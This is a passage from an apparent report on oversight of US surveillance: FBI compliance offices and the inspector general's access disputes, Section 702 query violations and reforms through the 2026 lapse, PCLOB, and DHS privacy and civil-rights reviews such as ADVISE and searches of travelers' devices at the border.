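In July 2007 the Justice Department (2007) told Congress that the FBI would set up an Office of Integrity and Compliance to find where the FBI might break the law before it did so. Mueller chaired the council that oversaw the work. Five committees of senior managers, each responsible for an area such as national security or criminal investigations, listed and ranked the legal risks in their area. Small teams then studied the biggest risks, and the manager responsible for each, the "risk owner", decided how to reduce it.

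DOJ OIG thought the new office could be valuable but doubted that it was strong enough. Managers ranked the legal risks in their own programs, and might focus on the ones that mattered most to them. The FBI replied that managers would take the rankings more seriously if they made them themselves. The office had fourteen authorized posts and relied on other parts of the FBI for most of the investigating. Some of the inspectors it depended on would soon return to working alongside colleagues they had criticized. The inspector general recommended a much larger permanent staff that could lead the investigations itself.

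The FBI exempted national security letters from the new ranking process, reasoning that the inspector general and the bureau's own inspectors had already identified the risks. So the office that grew out of the scandal had little to do with the letters. It was supposed to prevent future scandals, but this was harder because it depended on managers to tell it where to look.

### What did not change

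The inspector general's reviews did not narrow the FBI's power to issue national security letters. The FBI made 49,425 requests in 2006, before the first report came out, and Congress afterward kept the relevance standard and did not require a judge's approval. The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing eleven days after the 2007 report appeared, but the main change to the statutes came in 2015, when the USA FREEDOM Act ended bulk collection and required each letter to name a specific person, account or similar term.

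Two weaknesses inside the FBI also survived the first round of reforms. Field office lawyers still reported to the heads of their offices, though FBI headquarters told them to review letters independently. The FBI also still stored records for long periods about people who had turned out to be innocent. A working group led by the Justice Department's privacy officer proposed rules for these records in August 2007. DOJ OIG judged that the proposal did too little to label the records or limit how long the FBI kept them, and by February 2008 the department had withdrawn it for more work.

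These outcomes follow from the job Congress gave the inspector general, which was to find improper or illegal use of the letters. The office did that very well. It was up to Congress to decide whether the law should let the FBI collect so many people's records. Something similar happened at the NSA after 2009, when better compliance made a broad power run more smoothly.

### A late legal argument

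The 2010 investigation also showed how little an inspector general can do when an agency disputes the law instead of the facts. As the office was finishing its report, the FBI newly argued that federal law allowed telephone companies, in some circumstances, to give it certain records voluntarily, without a subpoena, a national security letter or an emergency. The FBI had not relied on this theory when it sent the exigent letters.

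The Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, agreed with the FBI in January 2010. Under the theory, the FBI might be able to obtain similar records in the future without any formal demand, although the false statements in the exigent letters were still false. The inspector general could not overrule the opinion or challenge it in court, but recommended that the department tell Congress about it so that legislators could decide whether the FBI should have such a power.

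The public version of the report blacked out the central details. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the opinion, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could keep it secret. An inspector general can look for a subpoena to prove that an official lied about it, but there is no comparable way to settle a disagreement about what a statute permits. The department's own lawyers had the last word on that inside the executive branch.

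### The dispute over "all records"

The same lawyers soon had to decide what the inspector general could read. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their agencies, and for years the FBI let the Justice Department's inspector general see some of its most sensitive files. Brian told Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All* that this changed when FBI lawyers began raising legal objections. POGO's *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act* dates the change to 2010, when the Justice Department and other agencies began vetting and redacting sensitive documents before handing them over.

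The dispute centered on grand jury material, the contents of wiretaps, and consumer credit information. A separate statute or court rule restricted disclosure of each. The credit restriction came from a section of the Fair Credit Reporting Act that also authorizes one type of national security letter, so the FBI's argument covered some of the records the inspector general needed to check the letters.

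In December 2011 the acting inspector general, Cynthia Schnedar, sent the attorney general a memorandum on her office's access to grand jury material. She sent the deputy attorney general another on access to wiretap material. The department had asked the Office of Legal Counsel for an opinion that year but withdrew the request, and did not ask again until May 2014. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion in July 2015, more than three and a half years after Schnedar's memoranda.

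In the meantime, the inspector general needed approval from the attorney general or the deputy to see the three kinds of record. Michael Horowitz, Schnedar's successor, testified that they could give it only if they decided that the review would help them manage the department (Horowitz, 2015). The department's leaders thus controlled evidence for reviews that might criticize them. According to Fox Business' *Justice Department inspector general criticizes legal opinion on access to documents*, Horowitz also complained that such obstacles delayed his reports.

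Perkins and Uriarte (2015), however, testified for the department that they knew of no case in which the inspector general had asked for these records and not received them, and that such records were a very small part of what the office requested. Both accounts can be true, because the department was describing whether the records eventually arrived, while Horowitz objected to the wait and to having to ask. Even if a department has granted every earlier request, it can still refuse the one that would embarrass it most.

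The Office of Legal Counsel (2015) sided mainly with the FBI. It concluded that the limits on disclosure applied even when the inspector general invoked the right to all records. The department could still share the material in many cases, but not when a review had only an "attenuated" connection to criminal law enforcement (quoted in Government Executive's *Inspectors General Lose Bid to Expand Access to Agency Documents*, 2015). The same day, DOJ OIG (2015) responded that the opinion "undermines the OIG's independence".

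The 1978 act gave inspectors general access to "all records" but did not say what should happen when another law forbade disclosure. The secrecy laws listed who could receive the protected information, and inspectors general were not on the lists. The department's lawyers treated these specific bans as overriding the general right of access. Their reading was a defensible way to reconcile the statutes, but it let an agency withhold records from its inspector general simply because Congress had not mentioned inspectors general when it wrote a secrecy law.

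Congress first tried a temporary remedy, a clause in the 2016 spending law. It barred the department from using its money to deny the inspector general records unless a statute expressly mentioned the inspector general and expressly limited access. The Office of Legal Counsel (2016) then had to write another opinion, this one on how the clause affected the protected records.

The Inspector General Empowerment Act made the rule permanent and extended it to all 72 federal inspectors general. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2016, two days after the House, as Government Executive's *Inspector General Empowerment Act Clears Congress* (2016) reported. Agencies can no longer withhold records from inspectors general by citing a secrecy law that does not mention inspectors general. The act also made it easier for inspectors general to compare government databases by exempting those comparisons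 from some Privacy Act procedures.

The 2016 act settled the legal argument but did not let an inspector general sue an agency that ignored the law. Homeland Security later denied its inspector general access to databases, and the FBI closed some of its internal audit units in 2025.

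## FBI searches of messages collected under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives the FBI the contents of people's messages, while national security letters give it only records. In 2008, Congress enacted the section, letting the government collect the emails, calls and other messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, and FBI staff can search the stored messages for an American's name, telephone number or email address without a warrant.

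Between 2016 and 2021, FBI staff ran tens of thousands of searches that broke the rules. Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI found many of them, and the surveillance court pressed the FBI to change. The error rate fell sharply after the FBI altered its software. In 2025, several of the program's watchdogs lost members or were downgraded.

### How the collection works

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve certifications. Each covers a category of intelligence, such as terrorism or foreign governments, and comes with rules for choosing targets, searching the collected messages and protecting Americans' information. Once the court approves, the government can order American communications companies to hand over a target's messages. No judge reviews the individual targets, who number in the hundreds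 of thousands each year, according to Michigan Public (2026).

A target must be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. If the target exchanges emails with someone in Ohio, the government gets those emails too. The FBI receives only the messages of targets who are relevant to its own full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 percent of all targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

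Officials call a search a "query". A search for an American, a permanent resident, or an American company is a "U.S. person query". Anyone running a query must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid pulling up unrelated material.

Three federal appeals courts have held that the government needs no warrant to collect Americans' messages in this way. Congress has long argued about the later step, when an FBI employee searches the collected messages for those of a particular American.

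### Who found the improper searches

The FBI's own auditors and lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review the searches. The lawyers must report every violation they discover to the surveillance court, which examines the FBI's record before it approves the rules for another year. The Justice Department's inspector general and PCLOB periodically study the program and publish reports.

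The National Security Division's lawyers noticed the FBI's improper searches. They found little wrong in the program's first years but a growing number of improper searches from about 2016, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Many FBI employees had misunderstood the rules. Some ran long lists of names to see whether anything bad turned up, without reason to expect that each name would produce foreign intelligence. A tool for "batch jobs" let them search a whole list under one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

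In 2020 and 2021 the lawyers reported searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, for suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and for members of Congress.

The software caused other violations. When an employee searched several FBI databases at once, the software included the Section 702 messages unless the employee opted out. The FBI had designed it that way so that staff would not miss a threat. Some employees therefore searched the messages without knowing it, as NSA analysts had done with the telephone records in 2008.

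In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required staff to write down why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI did not, so the Justice Department's lawyers had trouble judging its searches afterward. Lawyers the court had appointed as outside advisers proposed the same requirement for the FBI, which adopted a version of it in 2019.

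In 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent". Over a three-month period, FBI staff had reported no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, which the court wrote "strains credulity". Because the court approves the program for only a year at a time, it has something close to the power to stop it. It let the searches continue, but the government had to return each year to explain the FBI's record.

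The FBI's auditors arrived late. Attorney General William Barr authorized an Office of Internal Auditing in August 2020, about four years after the department's lawyers had spotted the trend. Its first audit examined 2,159 searches from 2020 and early 2021 and found that 82 percent met the standard. In the second, which covered 558 searches from mid-2021 to March 2022, the figure was 96 percent. (Both samples also included searches of messages that the FBI had collected under ordinary surveillance warrants.)

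The inspector general reviewed the FBI's use of Section 702 in 2012 and did not publish another review until 2025. PCLOB described the violations in a public report in 2023.

The National Security Division's lawyers did better than the field office lawyers who had failed to stop improper national security letters. The division's lawyers did not work for the FBI, and they could report to a judge.

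### How the FBI changed its software

In 2019 the FBI changed its systems so that users had to mark whether a search term identified an American. For terms that did, the software hid the messages until the user gave a reason. But users could pick the reason from a menu, and the court doubted that this was the written statement of facts that the rules required. In the fall of 2021 the FBI replaced the menu with an empty text box. Some employees then found ways to read the messages without filling it in, so from September 2023 users had to write the reason before the search would run.

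A simpler change probably had a larger effect. In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed the default setting, so that searches excluded Section 702 messages unless the user chose to include them. This stopped most of the accidental searches. Searches for Americans fell by 93 percent between the first and second halves of 2021, but that comparison exaggerates the effect because one employee had run several huge batches of searches in the first half to look for victims of a Russian cyberattack.

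In June 2021 the FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended the requirement to all batches. Justice Department lawyers review every batch. Between that extension and the inspector general's 2025 review, they found only two batched searches that failed the standard.

From March 2022, the FBI also required its deputy director to approve searches for politicians and journalists, and an FBI lawyer to approve searches for religious leaders. In 2023 it introduced penalties for careless searching, starting with loss of access and retraining.

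In April 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote most of these changes into law. The act also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, except in emergencies, and required the Justice Department to audit each search within 180 days. It banned most searches that aim only to find evidence of a crime, but it did not require a warrant.

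### Error rates and yearly counts

Justice Department lawyers found that about 9.4 percent of the searches they reviewed failed the standard in 2021 and 3.1 percent in 2022. In the year after the 2024 act, they checked all 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as searches for Americans, and 0.7 percent failed.

The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the earlier figures come from a changing selection of field offices. One person could also distort them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes that the overall error rate from December 2023 to May 2024 was 5.29 percent, but would have been 1.61 percent without one analyst's mistakes.

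The number of searches fell faster than the error rate. In the official yearly counts, each year runs from December to November, and repeated searches for the same term count as one.

| Year ending in November | FBI search terms for Americans |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The change to the default setting explains much of the drop after 2021, but not the drop of more than 90 percent between 2023 and 2024. Nobody has properly studied the cause of the later drop. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the forms were long, that staff were tired of answering auditors' questions, and that many feared punishment, which some called "FISA jail". The fear seems out of proportion, because by November 2024 the FBI had judged more than 800 cases under its new penalty rules and found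 negligence in six. None of the witnesses who ran searches themselves said they were reluctant to do so, though they had heard colleagues say they were.

Some officials worry that the FBI now misses threats because its staff run too few searches. The Justice Department told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that some employees read the collected messages by hand instead of searching them. If that is common, the lower search counts overstate the gain in privacy, because employees can still come across Americans' emails that way.

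### The inspector general's review of October 2025

Congress ordered the review in the 2024 act. The inspector general's staff interviewed 26 people, read court opinions and audit records, and watched demonstrations of the search systems. They concluded that the FBI had carried out every reform in the act and was "no longer engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying of U.S. persons".

Most of the remaining errors were minor. Of the 9,089 searches, 127 broke a rule, and 68 of those failed the standard itself. In 37 of the 68, the user had mistyped the search term, and in 13 the user had failed to narrow the search, usually by leaving out limits that a lawyer had approved. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. Most of the other violations were searches that a lawyer had not approved in advance, and nearly half of those happened in the first two months after that approval became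 mandatory.

The review is limited to a single year, and the inspector general declined to predict that the improvement would last. The staff relied on the decisions of the National Security Division's lawyers instead of judging any searches themselves. That was a reasonable way to use a small team, but it means the review does not independently confirm the lawyers' audits.

The audits also depend on the FBI's labels. The lawyers check every search that the FBI has marked as a search for an American, but only a sample of the much larger group marked as searches for foreigners. When they examined 10,667 searches from that larger group, they found that 64 were for Americans. That is a small share, but some improper searches for Americans probably escape review.

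The inspector general could say little about the most sensitive searches. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, said he examined each request in detail and refused several. The FBI kept no record of the refusals, so nobody could check which requests he had refused or why. His successor, Dan Bongino, declined an interview, and the inspector general decided not to compel one because Bongino held the job for only about a month of the review period.

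The 2024 act bars political appointees from approving these searches. Bongino had not been a career FBI employee, but the bureau appointed him to a career position, as it had done with earlier deputy directors, so the ban did not apply to him. The inspector general found no violation.

The inspector general made four recommendations. One was that the FBI record every request for a sensitive search, even if the deputy director refuses it. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough. Another recommendation was that the Justice Department's lawyers keep checking every search for an American after April 20, 2026, when the act's audit requirement was due to end.

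### Searches that nobody counted

In August 2024, National Security Division lawyers visiting an FBI field office noticed a feature of the bureau's main search system. After running a search, a user could pick a person from a list of "participants" who had communicated with a target, and then read that person's messages. The FBI treated this as sorting the results. The lawyers decided it was a new search that, if the participant was an American, needed a written reason and a lawyer's approval like any other.

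The system had included this filter since 2014 but had never recorded its use. Nobody can now determine how many times FBI staff used it to pick out Americans, and the yearly counts up to 2024 don't include those searches. The FBI switched the filter off in February 2025 and later restored a version that records each use as a search. This change may explain some of the increase in the 2025 count.

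The lawyers thought that most searches with the filter would have met the standard if the original search did. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged the risk to privacy "likely to have been minimal", because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already found. The Board has a fair point about what users could see, but selecting one American from the results of a search for a foreign suspect still singles out that American, which is the act the rules are supposed to control.

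The case also shows the value of direct access. The National Security Division's lawyers cannot access the system themselves. The FBI sends them logs of its searches each week, but those logs did not record use of the filter. The lawyers discovered the filter only because they were in the room while someone was using the system, ten years after the FBI had introduced it.

The surveillance court described the filter in a March 2025 opinion, which the government later published in part. The court's March 2026 opinion, from the next yearly renewal, is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found further problems. When Congress extended Section 702 in April 2026, Senator Ron Wyden obtained an agreement to release a secret ruling on the law's use, according to Malay Mail (2026).

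### The FBI's auditors after 2025

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing lost its separate status, but its auditors kept working, contrary to news reports in May 2025 that the FBI had closed the office. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI told the staff in March 2025 that it would move them into the Inspection Division and eliminate the post of assistant director, which Barr had specified for the head of the office. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over, reporting to the head of the Inspection Division.

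In December 2025, FBI and Justice Department officials told PCLOB that the office's work and staffing had not changed. PCLOB reported that a team of seven auditors was reviewing every search for an American each week.

The office had been weak before the move. During the inspector general's review, the unit that audited national security work had three employees, three contractors, no lawyers and more than a dozen vacancies. A government hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped it from hiring candidates it had already found, and the contract that supplied half its workers was due to end in 2026. The National Security Division's lawyers did not think the auditors had enough expertise to decide alone which violations the department had to report to the court.

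The auditors had still built two useful tools. One shows FBI managers and lawyers the searches in their offices almost as they happen, and the other warns users when a planned search looks improper. The inspector general could not yet tell whether the loss of rank would make the auditors less effective.

### The removal of PCLOB's members

In January 2025 the White House told PCLOB's three Democratic members to resign, and President Trump dismissed them when they did not. That left the board with one member, Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

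Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. PCLOB's statute does not mention removal, so they had to argue that Congress had meant to protect members from dismissal at will, since the board could hardly review the President's counterterrorism programs if he could fire its members for any reason. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's violations in 2009 while serving on the surveillance court, agreed. An appeals court suspended his order, and Williams was still the only member in April 2026.

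In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, which raised the wider question of the President's removal power. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although its statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. LeBlanc and Felten had a weaker claim than Slaughter because they were asking a court to infer a protection that the commission's statute states explicitly.

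### PCLOB's reports of 2023 and 2026

In September 2023 PCLOB had all five members. They agreed that Section 702 was valuable but split three to two over searches for Americans, as the board had over the NSA's telephone records. The three in the majority, whom Trump later dismissed, wanted the surveillance court to approve each search. Williams and the other Republican, Richard DiZinno, argued that this would cripple the searches.

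In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote of 212 to 212, so PCLOB's majority did not get its way. But the 2024 act included several of the board's other recommendations, as the inspector general noted. PCLOB's report therefore had some influence, partly because the law was about to expire and Congress had to vote on it anyway.

PCLOB's staff wrote the April 2, 2026 report under Williams. The full board had approved the project in December 2024 but no longer had a quorum to vote on the result. The staff looked only at changes since 2023. They called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools, found that the reforms were working, and emphasized the concern that FBI employees were now searching too little.

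Critics attacked the report at once. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it the work of "a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns". Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said it was "not a real PCLOB report" because Congress had designed an independent board with several members. Wyden accused Williams of telling Trump to do more warrantless spying. A PCLOB spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules the full board had adopted in October 2024 for working without a quorum.

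The critics are right about the board's independence, but this does not make the report's figures wrong. Its finding that FBI staff now mostly follow the rules matches those of the inspector general and the surveillance court, although all three relied heavily on the same lawyers' audits. The staff also published numbers that are awkward for the FBI:

- Searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.
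- Searches that FBI staff ran in batches rose from 673 to 3,486.
- FBI staff ran 114 searches in 2024 solely to find evidence of a crime. In 2025 they ran 1,081 using terms for Americans, though this figure may count some terms more than once.

The FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied why sensitive searches had increased, but suggested "significant operational need" and better training as reasons. It explained the rise in batches partly by its duty to find and disclose evidence in criminal cases, which is an exception to the ban on crime-only searches. Those explanations may be correct, but PCLOB had only one member, so no other member could dissent and argue that they were not enough, or argue again for approval by a judge.

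### The lapse of Section 702

The 2024 act was due to expire in April 2026. Congress passed two short extensions that spring, but the House voted against a third on June 11. Section 702 lapsed at the end of June 12, for the first time since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that a transition clause keeps any existing order or authorization in force until it expires. The surveillance court had renewed its approval in March, so the government can keep collecting until March 2027. Before the lapse, the Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, had argued that this clause disproved claims that surveillance would "go dark".

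Two of its experts, Hannah James and Elizabeth Goitein, also said the FBI might still be able to search the messages for Americans, according to Malay Mail. The court's March approval covers the FBI's rules for those searches, so the rules should last as long as the collection does.

It was less clear in June whether agencies could add new foreign targets under the old approvals, and whether companies would keep cooperating (Defense One, 2026). If a company refused, the government could ask the court to compel it, and the court would typically have up to 30 days to rule.

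In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government's supporters considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass, while advocacy groups opposed this and again demanded a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, pushed for renewal before the newly elected Congress took office (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of early December 2026, Congress had not restored the law, and the FBI was using messages collected under a court approval that had about three months left.

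## Privacy and civil rights offices at the Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security has two internal offices that advise it on rights. The Privacy Office reviews how the department handles personal data. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL) covers discrimination, free speech, mistreatment by officers and most other rights, and it also investigates complaints from the public. Both offices can object before a program starts, while the FBI's outside auditors mostly found the bureau's violations afterward. But neither office has a judge to report to, and managers can reject their advice.

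The Privacy Office helped end a data-mining system called ADVISE in 2007, though the system had other serious problems. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL) had less success with border searches of laptops and phones and with the government's storage of Americans' data. In March 2025 the department dismissed almost all of CRCL's staff.

### ADVISE

ADVISE, short for Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight and Semantic Enhancement, was software for finding connections across many databases. The department's Science and Technology Directorate began work on it in early 2003 with national laboratories that had developed similar tools for another intelligence agency. At the time, the department's analysts read through incoming information manually and used ordinary office software to search it for keywords.

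According to the DHS Privacy Office's *ADVISE Report* (2007), the new system had three layers. Operators sorted the contents of records into categories such as people, organizations and events, then loaded them into the first layer. The second layer joined records from different sources wherever it found an exact match. The third displayed the results as a diagram of linked points, each of which led back to the original document. If one database listed Dick as attending a meeting and another listed Jane, the diagram would connect Dick to Jane through the meeting, and an analyst would then have to decide whether the link meant anything.

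Such a link may help uncover a plot. It is also new information about Dick and Jane that neither database contained, so the Privacy Office wanted to review the combined data as well as the original sources.

By 2005 the directorate was running three pilots. One dealt with biological threats and another with terrorist groups' ability to obtain weapons of mass destruction. The third, the main demonstration, was for the department's own intelligence analysts. The pilots used live data, including personal information, but the managers had not done privacy impact assessments. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an assessment before an agency builds or buys a system that handles such information, and the department's own guidance required one before any pilot test.

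The DHS Office of Inspector General's *ADVISE Could Support Intelligence Analysis More Effectively* (2007) explains how the Privacy Office overlooked ADVISE. The office began work in 2003 with a chief privacy officer and one assistant. They could not review every computer project in the new department, so they concentrated on projects whose managers had completed a business case, the document that justifies spending on a system. ADVISE cost about $42 million through fiscal 2007, enough to require a business case, but its managers did not know about the requirement and never wrote one.

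The Privacy Office did not know the pilots were using live data, according to the inspector general's audit, quoted in Infowarrior's *DHS Data Mining Program Suspended After Evading Privacy Review*. In July 2006, about a year and a half after the pilots began, the office described the ADVISE tool in a report to Congress, apparently still unaware that they used live data.

### Why ADVISE ended

The Christian Science Monitor had already described the program in February 2006, and later that year Congress ordered reviews from the inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In February 2007, GAO (2007) recommended that the department immediately carry out a privacy impact assessment of the ADVISE tool. In June, a House spending bill included a provision to withhold the program's money until the department submitted one, according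 to Government Executive's *Lawmakers move to halt funds for data-mining plan* (2007).

The Privacy Office opened a review after conversations with the directorate suggested that the pilots were using personal data without the required documents. It examined six uses of ADVISE and confirmed in July 2007 that some had done so. One test avoided the problem by using artificial records. The office also found that the data in all six came from collections the department had already announced to the public, as the Privacy Act requires.

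The Privacy Office disagreed with GAO about what to assess. It argued that the ADVISE software contained no data until someone installed it for a particular purpose, so only the individual installations needed assessments. For the software itself, it proposed a guide, still in draft, to help engineers build in privacy protections from the start.

The head of the directorate, Jay Cohen, made a similar point in his rebuttal to the inspector general, calling ADVISE "little more than an empty framework" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system*). That reasonably describes the software, but it does not excuse the pilots, which were full of data.

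The directorate stopped the pilots before the Privacy Office published its report, and the inspector general attributed the decision to privacy concerns. EFF's *Analysis Dissemination Visualization Insight and Semantic Enhancement (ADVISE)* records that the department later dropped ADVISE and turned to commercial software.

The reviews therefore had leverage over the pilots, but they probably would not have ended a popular system. The department's intelligence analysts did not use their pilot because it held too little data and was hard to operate. Other parts of the department did not want ADVISE either, and the directorate had found nobody to pay its running costs. The Privacy Office had asked the directorate only to complete the missing assessments before continuing, and the managers of the remaining projects were already drafting them. A unit that badly wanted ADVISE could have finished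 the assessments and kept the system.

### US-VISIT and the electronic passport

A privacy assessment is more useful when someone close to the engineers does it early. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, compares US-VISIT, Homeland Security's system for recording the fingerprints and photographs of foreign visitors, with the State Department's electronic passport. Both programs involved radio chips.

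The State Department wrote only a brief assessment of the electronic passport, whose original design would have let a nearby stranger with the right equipment read the owner's details from the chip. After heavy public criticism, the department added shielding to the cover and access control to the chip. Homeland Security examined US-VISIT earlier and more thoroughly, and Bamberger and Mulligan gave much of the credit to privacy staff who had expertise and standing inside the department.

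US-VISIT also had its own privacy officer, Steve Yonkers. When the program began sharing more data with law enforcement in 2005, the department revised the assessment to cover the new risks. Nextgov's *DHS says US-VISIT program is protecting privacy* (2005) lists the safeguards it described, including encryption, access controls and limits on collection.

Comparing two programs in two departments cannot prove that the privacy staff made the difference. But the ADVISE pilots ran in the same department as US-VISIT, during the same years and under the same Privacy Office, and nobody assessed their privacy risks. A central office was evidently not enough. US-VISIT also had someone inside the program whose job was to raise privacy issues, while the managers of ADVISE did not know they were supposed to. Years later, parts of the department again skipped privacy assessments when they bought phone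 location data.

### Searches of laptops and phones at the border

CRCL had a weak start. Its first head, Dan Sutherland, concentrated on disability rights and on outreach to Muslim and Arab Americans. The official in charge of its policy advice initially reported to the department's top lawyer. In 2009 fourteen civil rights and community groups complained that CRCL had made no "meaningful efforts" on problems such as religious profiling and badly run terrorist watchlists. Margo Schlanger, a law professor known for her work on prison reform, took over in 2010 and stayed for two years.

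She inherited a dispute over searches of travelers' electronic devices. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects people at the border, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which investigates border crimes, claimed the right to search any traveler's laptop or phone without any suspicion. Courts have long allowed such searches of luggage. Critics replied that a laptop may hold years of letters, photographs and business records, far more than the few papers in a suitcase.

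In August 2009 Secretary Janet Napolitano announced new rules for the searches and told CRCL to assess their effect on civil liberties. The rules did not require suspicion for a search, but they limited how long officers could keep a device without a manager's approval to five days at CBP and thirty at ICE.

More than two years later, Schlanger signed the resulting *Civil Rights/Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2011) from the DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL). She noted that the searches were rare. In fiscal 2010 an average of 29 million travelers a month passed through the ports of entry, and officers searched the devices of 383 of them. CRCL found no constitutional violation in the rules or in the way officers applied them.

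The main policy question was whether officers should need "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific facts that point to wrongdoing. CRCL advised against it, for several reasons:

- Travelers could sue over the grounds for ordinary searches, and the government might have to reveal secret information to defend itself.
- Officers sometimes had only seconds to decide, and might hesitate to act on a hunch that they could not put into words.
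- CBP and ICE had shown CRCL "some noteworthy" successes that began with such hunches.
- Officers very likely had reasonable suspicion in most cases anyway.

The last reason undercuts the others. If officers already have reasonable suspicion in most searches, a rule requiring it would prevent few of them and do little harm. CRCL gave no figures for how many searches were based on a hunch or how many of those found anything.

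CRCL recommended that CBP officers record their actual reason for each search. It also recommended an explicit ban on singling out travelers for their religion, a yearly check for ethnic imbalance at each port, closer supervision wherever an imbalance appeared, and better information for travelers on how to complain. Napolitano approved the recommendations in the spring of 2012.

Recording the reason for a search lets supervisors notice bad searches, as it later did at the FBI. But the FBI's reasons had to meet a legal standard, while border officers were allowed to give a hunch.

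### The dispute over the review

Sinnar objects that CRCL accepted the security case without testing it. The office disposed of the successful hunches in a single sentence, and there is no sign that it examined the cases or any data behind them. PCLOB later showed what such a test could look like when it went through the NSA's twelve telephone-record cases one by one. (Sinnar disclosed that she had earlier coauthored a report criticizing laptop searches.)

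Sinnar found the same habit in CRCL's review of fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. CRCL wrote that it was "unaware of any current civil rights or civil liberties violations" and did not ask whether the centers were useful. At about the same time, Senate investigators who had looked at much more data concluded that the intelligence was "often shoddy" and mostly unrelated to terrorism. She suspects that CRCL avoided such questions partly because its first three heads had no background in national security. Several former staff told her that law enforcement agencies did not respect the office for that reason.

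In *Offices of Goodness*, Schlanger defended the recommendations. She also denied that other parts of the department had dictated the review. She told Sinnar that she had circulated drafts for comment and wanted the agencies to agree to any changes, but that "it was my decision what those reports said." If so, CRCL was free to reach a different conclusion and believed the one it published internally.

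A more general defense is that CRCL had to choose which disputes to pursue. Schlanger called an appeal to the Secretary an "unattractive" option because it used up so much political capital. Some of her former staff thought she was too reluctant to appeal, and that this let CBP and ICE ignore the office. Both views are plausible. CBP did accept the modest recommendations, and an office that had demanded a suspicion requirement might have got nothing. But CRCL could have asked for evidence about the hunches without demanding the requirement, and Napolitano would then at least have known what she was giving up.

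CRCL's first analysis suggested that officers at New York's Kennedy Airport and Boston's airport were searching the devices of a disproportionate number of travelers with Arab or Muslim names, so the office prepared extra training for both airports. CBP then reviewed the records and reported that most of these travelers had been sent for inspection under mandatory instructions, not at an officer's discretion. In October 2012 Schlanger's successor, Tamara Kessler, withdrew the training because too few discretionary searches remained to show a pattern.

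CBP may well have been right, but the agency under review had reclassified its own records in a way that cleared it. CRCL's method also excluded travelers whom officers had stopped because of a watchlist or a targeting rule, so it could show whether individual officers were biased but not whether the lists contained a disproportionate number of Muslims.

The department published a two-page summary of the assessment in early 2013, but released the full text only that June, in response to a request from the American Civil Liberties Union. One of the union's lawyers criticized the report in Hauss (2013), *DHS Releases Disappointing Civil Liberties Report on Border Searches of Laptops*. The Secretary's office, not CRCL, decided whether to publish such reports. The delay made it harder for CRCL to draw on outside pressure, although its report would have given critics little to use.

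The searches became much more common afterward. CBP carried out 5,085 in fiscal 2012 and 33,295 in fiscal 2018 (Cope, 2019), so it was no longer true that they affected only a few hundred people a month. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld basic searches without suspicion in *Alasaad v. Wolf*, so CRCL's reading of the law has held up in that circuit. In January 2026 CBP issued a new directive on the searches, under which officers must follow different rules where regional courts require them (CBP, 2026).

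### Americans' data at the National Counterterrorism Center

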